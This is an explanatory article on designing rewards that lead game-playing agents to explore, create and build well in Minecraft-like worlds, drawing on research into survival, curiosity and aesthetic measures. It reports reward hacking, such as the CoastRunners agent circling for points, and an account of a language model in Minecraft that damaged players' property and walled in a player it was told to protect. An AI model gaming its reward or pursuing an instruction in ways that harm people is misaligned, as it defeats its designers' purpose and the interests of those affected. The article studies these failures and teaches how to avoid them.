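# Designing rewards for open-ended, creative and exploratory play in game-playing agents

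## Rewards and games without a winning condition

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings a larger total. In reward design, a person decides what number the agent will receive for each thing it does. In chess, the reward can come from the rules, since every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Sandbox games such as Minecraft, in which players set their own aims, have no such outcome. Players dig, wander, farm and build for as long as they like, and they admire one another's play for where someone went, what they made, and whether it was original or beautiful. A designer who wants an agent to play in that way has to build those values into the reward.

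### How an agent learns from reward

A simple example is a world of three cells in a row: a meadow with a berry bush, an empty field, and a mine with a diamond. The agent starts in the meadow. Its *state* is the cell it stands in. Its *actions* are picking a berry (in the meadow), walking one cell east, and digging (in the mine). Picking a berry gives a *reward* of 1, and the bush regrows at once. Walking gives no reward. Digging up the diamond gives 10 and ends the game. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, such as "always pick" or "walk to the mine and dig".

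Comparing two policies requires a single number for everything that follows from each. The usual choice is the *discounted return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight and keeps the sum finite in a game that never ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, picking berries forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Walking to the mine is worth 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Under the best policy, the agent therefore stays at the bush and never reaches the diamond.

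Small changes reverse that result. If the designer raises the diamond's reward to 13, the walk is worth 10.53 and the best policy goes to the mine. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.8 has the same effect, because the berries are then worth 5 and the original diamond 6.4. Only the designer's numbers differ between the three cases, while the world and the agent's abilities stay the same.

A real agent starts without these sums. It first acts more or less at random, and the learning algorithm makes actions that led to high returns more likely. An agent that has found the bush must give up some berries to discover the mine. Textbooks call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

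### Chess, Minecraft and Crafter

Chess shows how much an agent can learn from a clear winning condition. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. Its training signal was the final result of each game, scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of the 100 games in a match between them. It also discovered for itself the twelve openings that human players use most. AlphaZero received no reward for openings, captures or elegance, so any beauty people see in its chess is a by-product of learning to win. Rewarding captures would have been a mistake,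 since an agent can learn to take pieces and still lose the game.

Minecraft has no such result on which to base a reward. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), who built the research platform *MineDojo* on the game, point out that Minecraft "defines no specific reward to maximize and no fixed storyline". A player can try to defeat the ender dragon or build a copy of the Taj Mahal. For 1,581 of the tasks they wrote for agents, covering survival, harvesting, tool-making and combat, Fan and colleagues could supply a success function, which takes the state of the world and returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. For another 1,560 creative tasks, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", they could write the instruction and the starting conditions but no straightforward success function. This distinction holds even though the count of creative tasks is generous. According to *MCU* (2023),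 a later framework for evaluating Minecraft agents, many tasks on the list repeat one another and a large number of the creative ones are too hard even for human players.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft built for research, partly because there was no agreed measure. Each episode (one play of the game from start to finish) takes place in a new world of 64 × 64 cells. The agent sees an image of its surroundings and its inventory, and picks one of 17 actions at each step. It must eat, drink, sleep and avoid monsters, and the episode ends when it dies or after 10,000 steps. To measure what agents can do, Hafner listed 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. The agent receives +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for every health point it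 regains and minus 0.1 for every one it loses.

By that measure, agents have surpassed people. Hafner's five human experts scored 50.5%, and the best agent he tested in 2021 scored 10.0%. The agent in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) scored 58.1%, though it had ten million steps of experience and Hafner had allowed one million. It unlocked all 22 achievements at least once. But no achievement depends on whether a shelter is original or handsome, or whether the agent took an interesting route to the diamond, so a record score is weak evidence of the kind of play people admire.

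Three values matter in that kind of play. Exploration is finding out what the world contains and what one can do in it. Creativity, roughly, is making something both new and worth having. Aesthetic value is what people respond to when they find a building or a way of playing beautiful. An agent can easily achieve one of these without another. For example, a faithful copy of the Taj Mahal may be beautiful without being original, and an agent can explore a great deal by walking to every corner of the map without making anything.

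### Exploration as a means and as an end

Most research on exploration treats it as a way to a better score. Useful rewards are often sparse, so that the agent rarely meets one, or deceptive, so that early rewards lead it away from better ones. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that in both situations, an agent that relies on the game's own rewards can settle for a poor policy or receive no signal to learn from. The berry bush becomes deceptive once the diamond is worth 13. The agent gives up a berry with every step towards the mine, and nothing in its experience makes up for the loss until it has dug up the diamond once.

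A common remedy adds a second reward to the first:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The *extrinsic reward* $r_{\text{ext}}$ is given for events in the game, such as earning points, collecting items or staying alive. The *intrinsic reward* $r_{\text{int}}$ depends on the agent's own experience, such as how unfamiliar a place is to it, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much this reward counts. A bonus for entering new cells would reward the agent for its walk across the field.

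A designer who cares only about the diamond can let $\beta$ fall to zero once the agent has found the mine and judge the finished policy by its score. If the designer values the exploration itself, the bonus has to last, because an agent whose bonus has run out will go back to the berries. A long detour that finds a lake and no diamond then counts as a success. The designer also has to look at everything the agent did along the way, since the final policy may show little of it.

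*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats intrinsic reward as a heuristic for exploration and repeats a known criticism that many such rewards ignore where the extrinsic reward lies, so the agent explores promising and unpromising regions alike. This wastes effort if the designer wants the agent to score points, but it is hardly a fault if the designer wants the agent to see the whole game world.

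Crafter has a separate track for agents that never see the game's reward. Hafner trained one agent only on a bonus for unfamiliar images and compared it with an agent that acted at random. The bonus-trained agent drank water in 52.1% of episodes, against 9.3% for the random agent, and built a table in 16.7% against 4.4%. It planted saplings less often, in 21.4% against 44.6%. Its overall score was 2.0%, barely above the random agent's 1.6% and far below the 10.0% of the best agent trained on the game's reward. The bonus alone was therefore a poor way to get agents to unlock the game's 22 achievements. It is harder to tell from these figures whether the bonus produced good exploration, because Hafner chose the achievements and the agent may have spent its time on things outside that list.

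"Intrinsic" describes where a reward comes from, not why the designer wants it. An intrinsic reward can be just a tool for finding diamonds, and a designer who values exploration for its own sake might use an extrinsic reward, with a point for each new biome (a type of terrain such as desert or jungle).

An intrinsic reward does not guarantee good exploration, even when exploration is the only aim. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares policies by how well the experience each one gathers can stand in for the experience that other policies would have gathered. It presents a simple environment in which four well-known kinds of intrinsic reward fail. Under each, a policy can earn the maximum reward even though another policy gathers at least as much of this information in every respect and more in at least one. The paper also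 gives conditions under which existing intrinsic rewards do lead to the best exploration. These results concern only information, which is one of the things a player might value in exploring.

### Proxies and reward hacking

The curiosity bonus is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the designer uses in place of what they value. Designers can rarely avoid proxies, and many work well. The danger is *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

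The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect performance in the race. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and learned to turn in a wide circle, timed to hit them just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without needing to finish the race, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

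DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a problem of *reward shaping*, which means giving small rewards on the way to a goal so that the agent does not have to find it unaided. The points for targets changed which policy was best. In the lagoon, as with the berry bush in the three-cell world, a small reward that renews itself can outweigh a large one that comes once. On this account, the learning algorithm worked correctly, and more training would only have made the circling more precise.

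Crafter has a milder form of the same gap. Agents train on the reward, but Hafner ranks them by a separate score that averages the logarithms of their success rates, so that rare and difficult achievements count for more. Raising the success rate for collecting diamonds from 0 to 1% adds about thirteen times as much to that average as raising the rate for collecting wood from 90 to 95%. Hafner warns that an agent with limited capacity may earn its reward by perfecting easy tasks and ignoring hard ones, which barely raises the score.

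OpenAI's researchers could see that something had gone wrong with the boat because the goal of a boat race is obvious. A sandbox game has no winning condition to check behaviour against. If an agent in Minecraft keeps stacking blocks in new patterns, it may be playing inventively, or it may have found the easiest way to collect a novelty bonus. Players who admire automated mining machines might even consider the boat's circling ingenious. Whether a behaviour is a hack depends on what the designer wanted, so the designer has to decide that before looking at the agent.

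### A designer who wants an agent to play Minecraft well

Suppose a designer has a Minecraft-like world, enough computing power to train an agent, and the instruction that the agent should "play well". The work has six steps, and their order matters because each step can make later ones unnecessary or require the designer to return to an earlier one.

1. Test the obvious objective. Rewarding survival or score is cheap, and it might already produce the play the designer has in mind, although an agent can also survive by walling itself into a cave.
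2. Define the value. "Well" could mean seeing much of the world, inventing new things or building beautifully, and an agent that does one of these may neglect the others.
3. Check that a reward can express it. A reward that depends only on the current state and action may be unable to tell an agent's first glass tower from its fiftieth copy of the same tower.
4. Choose the terms. The designer picks the quantities that will stand in for the value, such as a bonus for unfamiliar places or a rating from human judges.
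5. Combine them. The agent still has to eat and stay alive, and a bonus with too much weight can crowd out everything else.
6. Judge the result by some means other than the reward that trained the agent. On its own score, the boat in the lagoon was an excellent racer.

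## Checking whether survival or score is enough

A designer can check on paper, before training anything, whether rewarding survival or score is enough. The designer works out which behaviour would earn the most reward, then asks whether a player watching it would call it good play. If so, the designer doesn't need to add other rewards.

### What the best policy would do

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it never dies, its return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, whatever it does. If exploring adds a 0.001 chance of death at each step, each step contributes 0.99 × 0.999 times as much as the one before, and the expected return drops to about 91. Under this reward, all perfectly safe lives are equally good, whether the agent builds a cathedral or stands still, and any life with a risk of death is worse.

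Standing still is very safe in Minecraft. Hunger does little to drive an agent outdoors, because the game takes food away only from players who exert themselves. According to the Minecraft Wiki article *Hunger*, breaking a block adds 0.005 to a hidden count called exhaustion, a jump adds 0.05 and a metre of sprinting adds 0.1, while ordinary walking and standing add nothing. Every 4 units of exhaustion removes one point of food, so an agent could dig out 800 blocks before losing a single point. A new player has 20 points on the food bar and 5 more in reserve. An empty bar is fatal only on the Hard setting, and on Normal the damage stops just short of death.

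The best policy for survival is to dig into a hillside, close the hole and wait, because nothing can reach the agent there and it never gets hungry. Players wouldn't call this good play, so survival is not enough in the standard game.

A designer could change the world instead of the reward. Passive Hunger, a modification on the website CurseForge, makes players grow hungry even when they are idle. It is meant partly to discourage idling on shared servers. At its default setting, an idle player loses one point every 200 seconds and would use up the initial 25 points in about 83 minutes. The agent would then need food, but a small wheat field inside the walls could provide it, so the best policy would be to stay in the hole and farm instead of just waiting there.

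Item counts fail in a different way. If every item is worth one point, the agent does best by collecting whatever comes fastest, which in Minecraft is probably dirt. If rare items are worth more, it may do best by digging one very large mine. Some players do enjoy mining, but the agent would have no reason to build anything with what it dug up.

A language model given similar aims in words has produced something close to both results. Micael's *AI trying to play Minecraft* reposts an account by the X user @repligate, who had put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a server with human players. When the players asked for gold, the model gathered it very effectively, but it left holes in the landscape for them to fall into and smashed the windows of their house every time it went in or out. When someone told it to protect @repligate, it killed approaching monsters within seconds, but it also wrote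 code that built a wall of blocks around the player and adjusted to their position when they tried to run away. @repligate at first took this for an attack. This is one person's recollection, and the model was following instructions rather than learning from a reward. Still, the same check would have caught the problem in advance, because a player behind a complete wall is about as safe as a player can be.

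### A Minecraft agent trained to survive

A team in an AI research programme trained a Minecraft agent with survival as the stated aim. Training from scratch would have taken far too long, so the team started from a model that OpenAI had already trained to imitate videos of human players and then to obtain a diamond pickaxe. They continued its training with the rewards below. For each reward, the last column shows how many steps the agent would have to stay alive to earn or make up the same amount.

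| Event | Reward | Equivalent in steps alive |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | 0.0002 per step | 1 |
| Entering a new patch of 4 × 4 blocks | 2 | 10,000 |
| Each point of damage | −2 | 10,000 |
| Discovering a new biome | 100 | 500,000 |
| Death | −300 | 1,500,000 |

If one step is one tick of the game's clock, a twentieth of a second, then the penalty for one death cancels the reward for almost 21 hours of survival. An agent that sat in a sealed hole for a full Minecraft day and night, which is 24,000 ticks, would earn 4.8 points, while walking a dozen blocks in a straight line over new ground could earn it 6. Almost all the reward available to this "survival" agent comes from exploring, and staying alive matters mainly because it avoids the penalties.

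The values in the table also determine how much danger the agent should accept. If we ignore what the agent might have earned later, a new patch is worth entering when the added risk of death is below 2 in 300, or one in 150, while a new biome justifies a risk of up to one in three. A designer can then ask whether a good player would take the same risks.

Agents died more often at night, and each death restarted the game in daylight, so the training data contained too little night-time play. The team therefore started 70% of episodes at night. They report that the trained agent travelled to unexplored areas, avoided monsters, drowning and falls, and behaved differently by day and by night. They judged that it moved over the terrain and avoided monsters significantly better than the model they had started from.

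This evidence is thin. The team described the improvement in words, without survival times or distances, and said they had no time to study exhaustively how the agent misbehaved. They also did not train a comparison agent on the 0.0002 survival reward alone, so the experiment does not show what that reward would do by itself. It does suggest that a mixture of exploration rewards and penalties can produce a roaming, careful agent.

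In the reverse experiment, the team tested whether an agent rewarded only for items would learn to survive in order to collect more. Common items such as wood and dirt were worth 1 point, mid-tier resources such as coal 5, and rare materials 25. The agent gathered items well but never learned to eat or build a shelter, and it kept dying from hunger or the dangers of the night.

A check on paper would have given a different answer here. A dead agent collects nothing, so the best possible hoarder would eat and take shelter. The deaths are therefore better evidence about the learner than about the reward. The team attributes them to the starting model's lack of survival habits to build on and to its training for the pickaxe, which had narrowed what it would try. In another experiment that supports this, they rewarded a similar model in five stages for collecting the materials for an iron sword.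 Under a wide range of training settings, it either kept to its old behaviour or wandered at random. A designer has to ask both what the best policy is and whether the agent has a realistic chance of finding it from where it starts.

### Equal survival, different play

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, gives survival an exact form as a reward:

$$r_t = \log P(A_{t+1} = 1 \mid s_t)$$

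Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $A_{t+1} = 1$ means that the agent is still alive at the next step. The chance of surviving a whole sequence of states is the product of the chances of surviving each step. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which a learning algorithm can treat as a sum of rewards.

Yoshida tested the reward in a grid of nine cells. The agent's battery lost 1% at every step and worked best at 60%. One kind of object recharged it by 5%, and another, the poison, halved the agent's chance of surviving the step. The agent did not know at first which object was which. An agent acting at random survived no more than about 25 steps. The trained agent lived much longer, kept its battery near the ideal level and typically ate no poison.

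The reward worked as intended, but it gives all safe lives the same score. The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so an agent can earn at most 0, and it earns that in any life without danger. Yoshida's agent stayed active because its battery kept running down. If the battery had stayed at 60%, the agent could have earned the same reward by pushing against a wall.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reverse the relation between living and acting. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent should try to do as many different things as possible over the long run, and staying alive is useful because it makes this possible. The return for a path $\tau$ through the world is

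$$R(\tau) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \ln\!\left(\pi^{\alpha}(a_t \mid s_t)\, p^{\beta}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right)$$

$\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$, and $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the world then moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each probability affects the reward. Because of the minus sign, unlikely actions and outcomes receive higher rewards than likely ones.

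With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the variety of actions counts. An agent that chooses evenly among nine actions earns ln 9, about 2.2, at each step. An agent that always takes the same action earns ln 1, which is 0. This is the same reward a dead agent gets, because it has only one action available.

The researchers compared three agents in a grid of four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. All three lost a unit of energy at every step and died when they ran out. One followed the occupancy principle, another learned to maximise food, and the third moved at random. The researchers made the food-seeking agent take random actions just often enough for it to survive as long as the occupancy agent. In episodes of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent went through all four rooms, and it visited every location unless each meal restored very little energy. When its energy ran low, it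 stopped roaming and walked straight to food. The food-seeking agent spent most of its time beside one source of food, and the random agent died before it had seen much.

Survival time alone would not have distinguished the agent that roamed the whole map from the one that stayed by its food.

Three further tests are closer to the designer's case, because the rival agents received a reward of 1 for each step alive and nothing else:

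- In a game of cat and mouse, the mouse could lure the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food. The survival agent went clockwise in 90% of its circuits, and the occupancy agent used both directions about equally.
- On a cart with a pole hinged to it, where letting the pole tilt beyond 36 degrees counted as death, the survival agent held the pole nearly upright. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side across the permitted range.
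- A simulated four-legged robot rewarded for survival spent long periods barely moving. Under the occupancy principle it walked, jumped and spun.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call some of this behaviour dancing and describe it as playful to the human eye, but they did not ask independent viewers to rate it. Greater variety is also expected from an agent trained for it. Still, the tests show that agents with similar lifespans can behave very differently, and that agents rewarded for staying alive tend to settle on one safe routine.

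Applying the principle to Minecraft would require care, because a player can press almost any key anywhere. With $\beta = 0$, an agent in a sealed cell could collect nearly the full reward by pressing keys at random, provided it did not break the walls. In the grid worlds, walls removed some moves, which gave the agent a reason to prefer open space.

### Surprise and the dark room

Injury and death are unusual events in most games, so a designer might try to get survival indirectly by rewarding the agent for keeping its world predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built such an agent; the name is short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. Its reward is

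$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a running estimate, fitted to what the agent has met so far in the episode, of how likely each state is. Familiar states earn more than strange ones. Over a whole episode, the reward favours low state entropy, which means spending most of the time in a few kinds of state.

The standard objection to rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise is the *dark room problem*. If the world is quiet, the agent can avoid surprise by finding a dull place and staying there, without having to learn anything. In Minecraft, it can seal itself in a hole, which is almost literally a dark room.

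Berseth and colleagues accept the objection for what they call stable worlds, where little happens unless the agent makes it happen, but they are interested in unstable ones. They picture a robot standing outdoors in changing weather. Building a shelter exposes the robot to some unfamiliar sights, but afterwards every day is much the same, so the robot encounters less that is unfamiliar overall. Tetris is also unstable, because new blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player clears them. Without seeing the score, the SMiRL agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly and without dying, as well as an agent trained directly on a penalty for losing. Agents that sought novelty stacked the blocks in ever more varied patterns and played worse as training went on. In the shooting game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs.

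One of the SMiRL tests also shows that the reward leads the agent to seek calm, even when it explores. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a room that the enemies could not enter, but the doors moved between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for rarely visited states, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting early surprises to reach the quiet room.

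Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable a range of games were and expected their method, SMiRL, to do badly on most of the Atari games they examined. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) later tested this directly by training agents without the game score and then measuring how much they scored. Three of the SMiRL researchers, including Berseth, also worked on this paper. SMiRL did best in Freeway, where the player crosses a road full of cars and keeping things calm largely coincides with not being run over. It did poorly in the other games because it hid from enemies and stayed in dark rooms if the game had them. One of those games was Space Invaders, which the earlier measurements had classed as unstable, so an unstable game does not guarantee active play.

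Fickinger and colleagues found that seeking novelty alone could get the agent killed in Freeway, Space Invaders and Doom, because dangerous situations offer many new observations. In their method, two policies take turns controlling the agent. The Explore policy tries to leave the agent in situations that will surprise the Control policy, which then tries to return it to familiar ones. Control receives the logarithm of how familiar each observation is, and Explore receives the negative of Control's total for the turn. If Control could always retreat to the same dark room, Explore would learn to lead the agent further away from it.

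The combined agent scored higher than all four rival methods in three of the four Atari games. In a separate set of grid worlds, it visited more rooms per episode than the comparison agents. At one stage of training in the grid worlds, Control learned to lock a door so that Explore could not easily return to a room full of random movement. These results support pairing a drive towards the unfamiliar with a drive towards safety. But they measure game score and rooms visited, so a designer who cares about building would need a different measure.

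### Worlds that force an agent to explore

The case for survival as a reward is stronger when the environment keeps putting the agent back in danger. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a variant of a Crafter-like game, to study agents the way biologists study foraging animals. Each arena is a new grid of 96 × 96 cells, and the agent sees only 9 × 11 of them at a time, about 1%. Cows appear at fixed places and wander. If the agent eats too many in one area, it has to go elsewhere until more arrive. Lakes never run dry, and predators appear near the food.

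The reward concerns only the state of the agent's body:

$$R(s_t) = 0.1 \times \Big(1 + \sum_{x} \operatorname{sign}(x_t - 5)\Big)$$

The reward is a sum over health, food, drink and energy. The agent earns 0.5 per step when all four are above 5, half their maximum, and loses 0.2 for each one that falls below. Eating when food is already above 5 earns nothing extra, and no term rewards exploration.

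The agents still explored, moving outwards through a new arena in widening loops before they began returning directly to known patches of food. By the end of an episode, most successful agents had covered most of the arena. They preferred to revisit patches where they had seen more cows and eaten less, and avoided those where they had met more predators. The researchers could also use an agent's internal state to estimate its position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They take this as a sign of memory and planning, although nobody had designed the agents to plan.

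The survival reward alone did not produce these results. The researchers also trained their agents to predict their own position. Without this extra task, the researchers could no longer recover the agents' past or future positions better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas. The agents also needed a network with memory.

The result also depends on how long the agents train. Early in training they stood near their starting point for long periods, and only after about 20,000 rounds of learning did they abruptly begin to travel further and make tools more often. A designer who had stopped before then would have concluded that survival alone only leads agents to wait.

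### Survival as a condition and as an aim

Survival can serve as the aim if no place stays safe and the skills that keep the agent alive are the ones the designer wants. ForageWorld meets the first requirement because food runs out locally, and Tetris meets it because the blocks keep coming. Standard Minecraft does not, because an agent can stay safe in one sealed hole for the whole game. A designer who wants resourceful, watchful play could add constant hunger, food that moves and monsters that dig, and might then need no other reward. A designer who wants building or beauty would need something more, because an agent can meet its needs without making anything attractive, however scarce food is.

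In most other cases, survival is better treated as a condition of play. An agent that dies on its first night will not explore or build much, so staying alive has to matter, but extra hours of life need not be rewarded in themselves. The designer can penalize death or treat survival as a constraint, and use other reward terms to motivate the agent. The roaming Minecraft agent's reward came close to this because it gave so little for time alive.

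Before any long training run, the designer can test whether survival or score is enough as a reward. A short script seals the agent in a hole and keeps it there, and the designer records how long it lives and how much it scores. If the script does about as well as a skilled human player on the proposed reward, the designer needs a different reward or a harsher world.

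## Defining creativity, beauty and open-endedness

A designer who has ruled out survival and score still has to define "playing well". Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have defined creativity, beauty, open-endedness and play precisely enough for the designer to choose among their definitions. The definitions differ in what the designer has to measure and whose experience is the baseline, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

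Three Minecraft builds, each within a space of 10 × 10 × 10 blocks, will help to compare them. The first is a solid stone cube. The second is a jumble in which each of the 1,000 cells holds one of 16 kinds of block, chosen at random. The third is a house on stilts with an upturned boat for a roof, a design nobody on the server has tried before. Most players would probably admire the house and ignore the other two.

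### Novelty, value and surprise

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea or object creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She treats creativity as a matter of degree, so the useful question is how creative something is and in what way.

"New" can mean new to the person who has the idea, which Boden calls P-creativity (for psychological), or new in human history, which she calls H-creativity. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. The designer of an agent needs a record of what that agent has already built to measure its P-creativity. Measuring H-creativity would require a record of everything anyone has built, so in practice the designer would compare the agent's work with a large library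 of human builds.

Training on human play makes it harder to define what is new to an agent. One team trained a Minecraft agent to survive, starting from a model that had learned to imitate videos of players. If an agent like that copies a boat-roofed house from one of the videos, the house is unlike its earlier builds, but the agent has already seen it in training. The designer has to decide whether the training videos count as part of the agent's past.

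Novelty alone is very easy to achieve. There are 16¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill the 1,000 cells, so the jumble is almost certainly new. Definitions of creativity therefore add a second test. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) starts from Runco and Jaeger's standard definition, which requires a creative product to be both original and effective, meaning useful or appropriate. The second test is harder to define. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) lists interesting, useful, beautiful, simple and richly complex among the meanings of "valuable". A designer can't maximise simplicity and rich complexity in the same build, so they have to specify which kind of value to reward.

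The surprise criterion excludes obvious changes. If an agent moves the door of a good house one block to the left, the result is new and just as useful, but few people would call it creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi compare this with patent law, which requires an invention to be useful, previously undisclosed and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. Measuring surprise requires a model of what a particular observer expects, because a house that surprises a beginner may not surprise an experienced builder.

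Boden matches three kinds of surprise to three ways of being creative. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, and it surprises us because the combination is improbable. She says the ideas need some intelligible link, or the process is like shaking marbles in a bag. In the boat roof example, the link is that hulls and roofs both keep water out. A computer can produce combinations endlessly, but in 2009 Boden thought this kind of creativity the hardest for computers, because a program would need a vast store of everyday knowledge to pick out the good ones. Franceschelli and Musolesi now credit agents built on language models with combinational creativity.

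*Exploratory* creativity finds something new within an existing style, and it surprises people because they had not realised the style allowed it. A player who knows how Minecraft villages look might design a bell tower that fits in perfectly. *Transformational* creativity changes one of the style's rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring when chemists thought of such molecules as strings. She concedes that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that the old rules did not. A designer who only counted broken rules would reward an agent for building a house with no door, so someone has to judge whether each change is deep.

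### Whether the product is enough

All these tests apply to the finished object. Franceschelli and Musolesi call this the functionalist view of creativity and contrast it with an ontological view, which also considers how the object came about, who made it and how the maker relates to other people's work.

On the functionalist view, a designer can score a build without knowing anything about the agent. The view also allows for creativity without a creator. For example, Minecraft's landscape algorithm occasionally produces a cliff that is new, surprising and worth visiting. Franceschelli and Musolesi likewise call nature functionally creative because people can find its shells and landscapes valuable, novel and surprising.

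The ontological view is much more demanding, and an agent could construct magnificent buildings without counting as creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that language-model agents lack an interest of their own in the task, lasting learning from what they have made, and intentions or a personality. They connect all three to a lack of consciousness. They do not think intrinsic rewards give an agent its own interest in the task, because earning points for novelty differs from enjoying a problem or reshaping it to make it more enjoyable.

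No reward term can show whether an agent enjoys building, but parts of the process are observable, such as whether the agent picks its own projects, tears down and revises its work, and reuses ideas from earlier builds. These signs matter to a designer who values the play as well as the buildings. An inventive process can also lead to an ordinary product. Franceschelli and Musolesi give the example of a chef who finds a new way to cut carrots for a stew that tastes the same as before. For most designers, the reward can be based on the functionalist view, with a recording of the agent at work as further evidence.

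Franceschelli and Musolesi also argue that language-model agents have not reached transformational creativity, since the agents work from a statistical model of what people have already written. This is difficult to check, as the two researchers describe testing for transformational creativity as an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, and Boden thinks the line such a test would have to draw is blurred.

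### Order and complexity

In 1933, the American mathematician George Birkhoff proposed that an object's beauty is its order divided by its complexity. Taking in a complex object requires effort, he reasoned, and symmetry or harmony rewards that effort. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, works through his formula for polygons:

$$M = \frac{O}{C} = \frac{V + E + R + HV - F}{C}$$

The complexity $C$ is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie. The order $O$ adds up points for symmetry about a vertical axis ($V$, up to 1), balance ($E$, up to 1), rotational symmetry ($R$, up to 3) and edges that follow a horizontal and vertical grid ($HV$, up to 2). It also subtracts up to 2 points ($F$) for unpleasant features such as very narrow angles. A six-pointed star standing on one point scores (1 + 1 + 3 + 1 − 0)/6 = 1. An upright square scores (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 0)/4 = 1.5,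 the highest score of any polygon.

The formula covers flat shapes, but every face of the stone cube is a square, so few shapes would score higher than the cube by this standard. Birkhoff warned that such a use of the theory "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

A designer could compute a measure like this from the shape alone. Birkhoff deliberately left out the observer's education and culture. He also left out usefulness, so a house doesn't score higher for having a door. When psychologists compared his scores with people's preferences in the 1930s and 1940s, they usually found little agreement. Douchová thinks these results need careful reading, because the studies measured preferences, which Birkhoff had set aside.

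Hübner and Ufken (2023), in *On the beauty of vases*, also found little support for Birkhoff's formula. They asked 60 people how much they liked 25 outline drawings of vases. The correlation between Birkhoff's measure and the average ratings was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance. The measure counts only exact proportions such as 1:1 and 1:2, and it gave the 25 vases just two different scores. A statistical model based on width and curvature accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, although it used eight terms to fit only 25 averages. Proportions clearly mattered to these viewers, but the ones Birkhoff had chosen in advance as ideal largely failed to predict what they liked.

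Dividing by complexity may itself be a mistake. *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity* describes studies by the psychologist Hans Eysenck which suggested that order and complexity both add to beauty. In Birkhoff's ratio, extra detail lowers the score unless it brings enough extra order, so the ratio is a poor way to reward elaborate buildings such as cathedrals.

### Berlyne's inverted U

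The psychologist Daniel Berlyne held that people generally prefer moderate complexity. In his model, as *Examining Complexity across Domains* describes it, complexity raises arousal and moderate arousal feels pleasant, so a graph of liking against complexity looks like an upside-down U.

The size of a compressed image file is a convenient measure of complexity, since repetitive images compress well. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) showed 30 people 144 computer-generated patterns, and file size had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings of complexity. The average ratings for liking formed the expected inverted U. But when the researchers grouped people by their ratings, they found that 20 of the 30 liked patterns less as complexity rose, and the other ten liked them more. A reward built on the average curve would lead an agent to make things of medium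 complexity, which neither group liked best.

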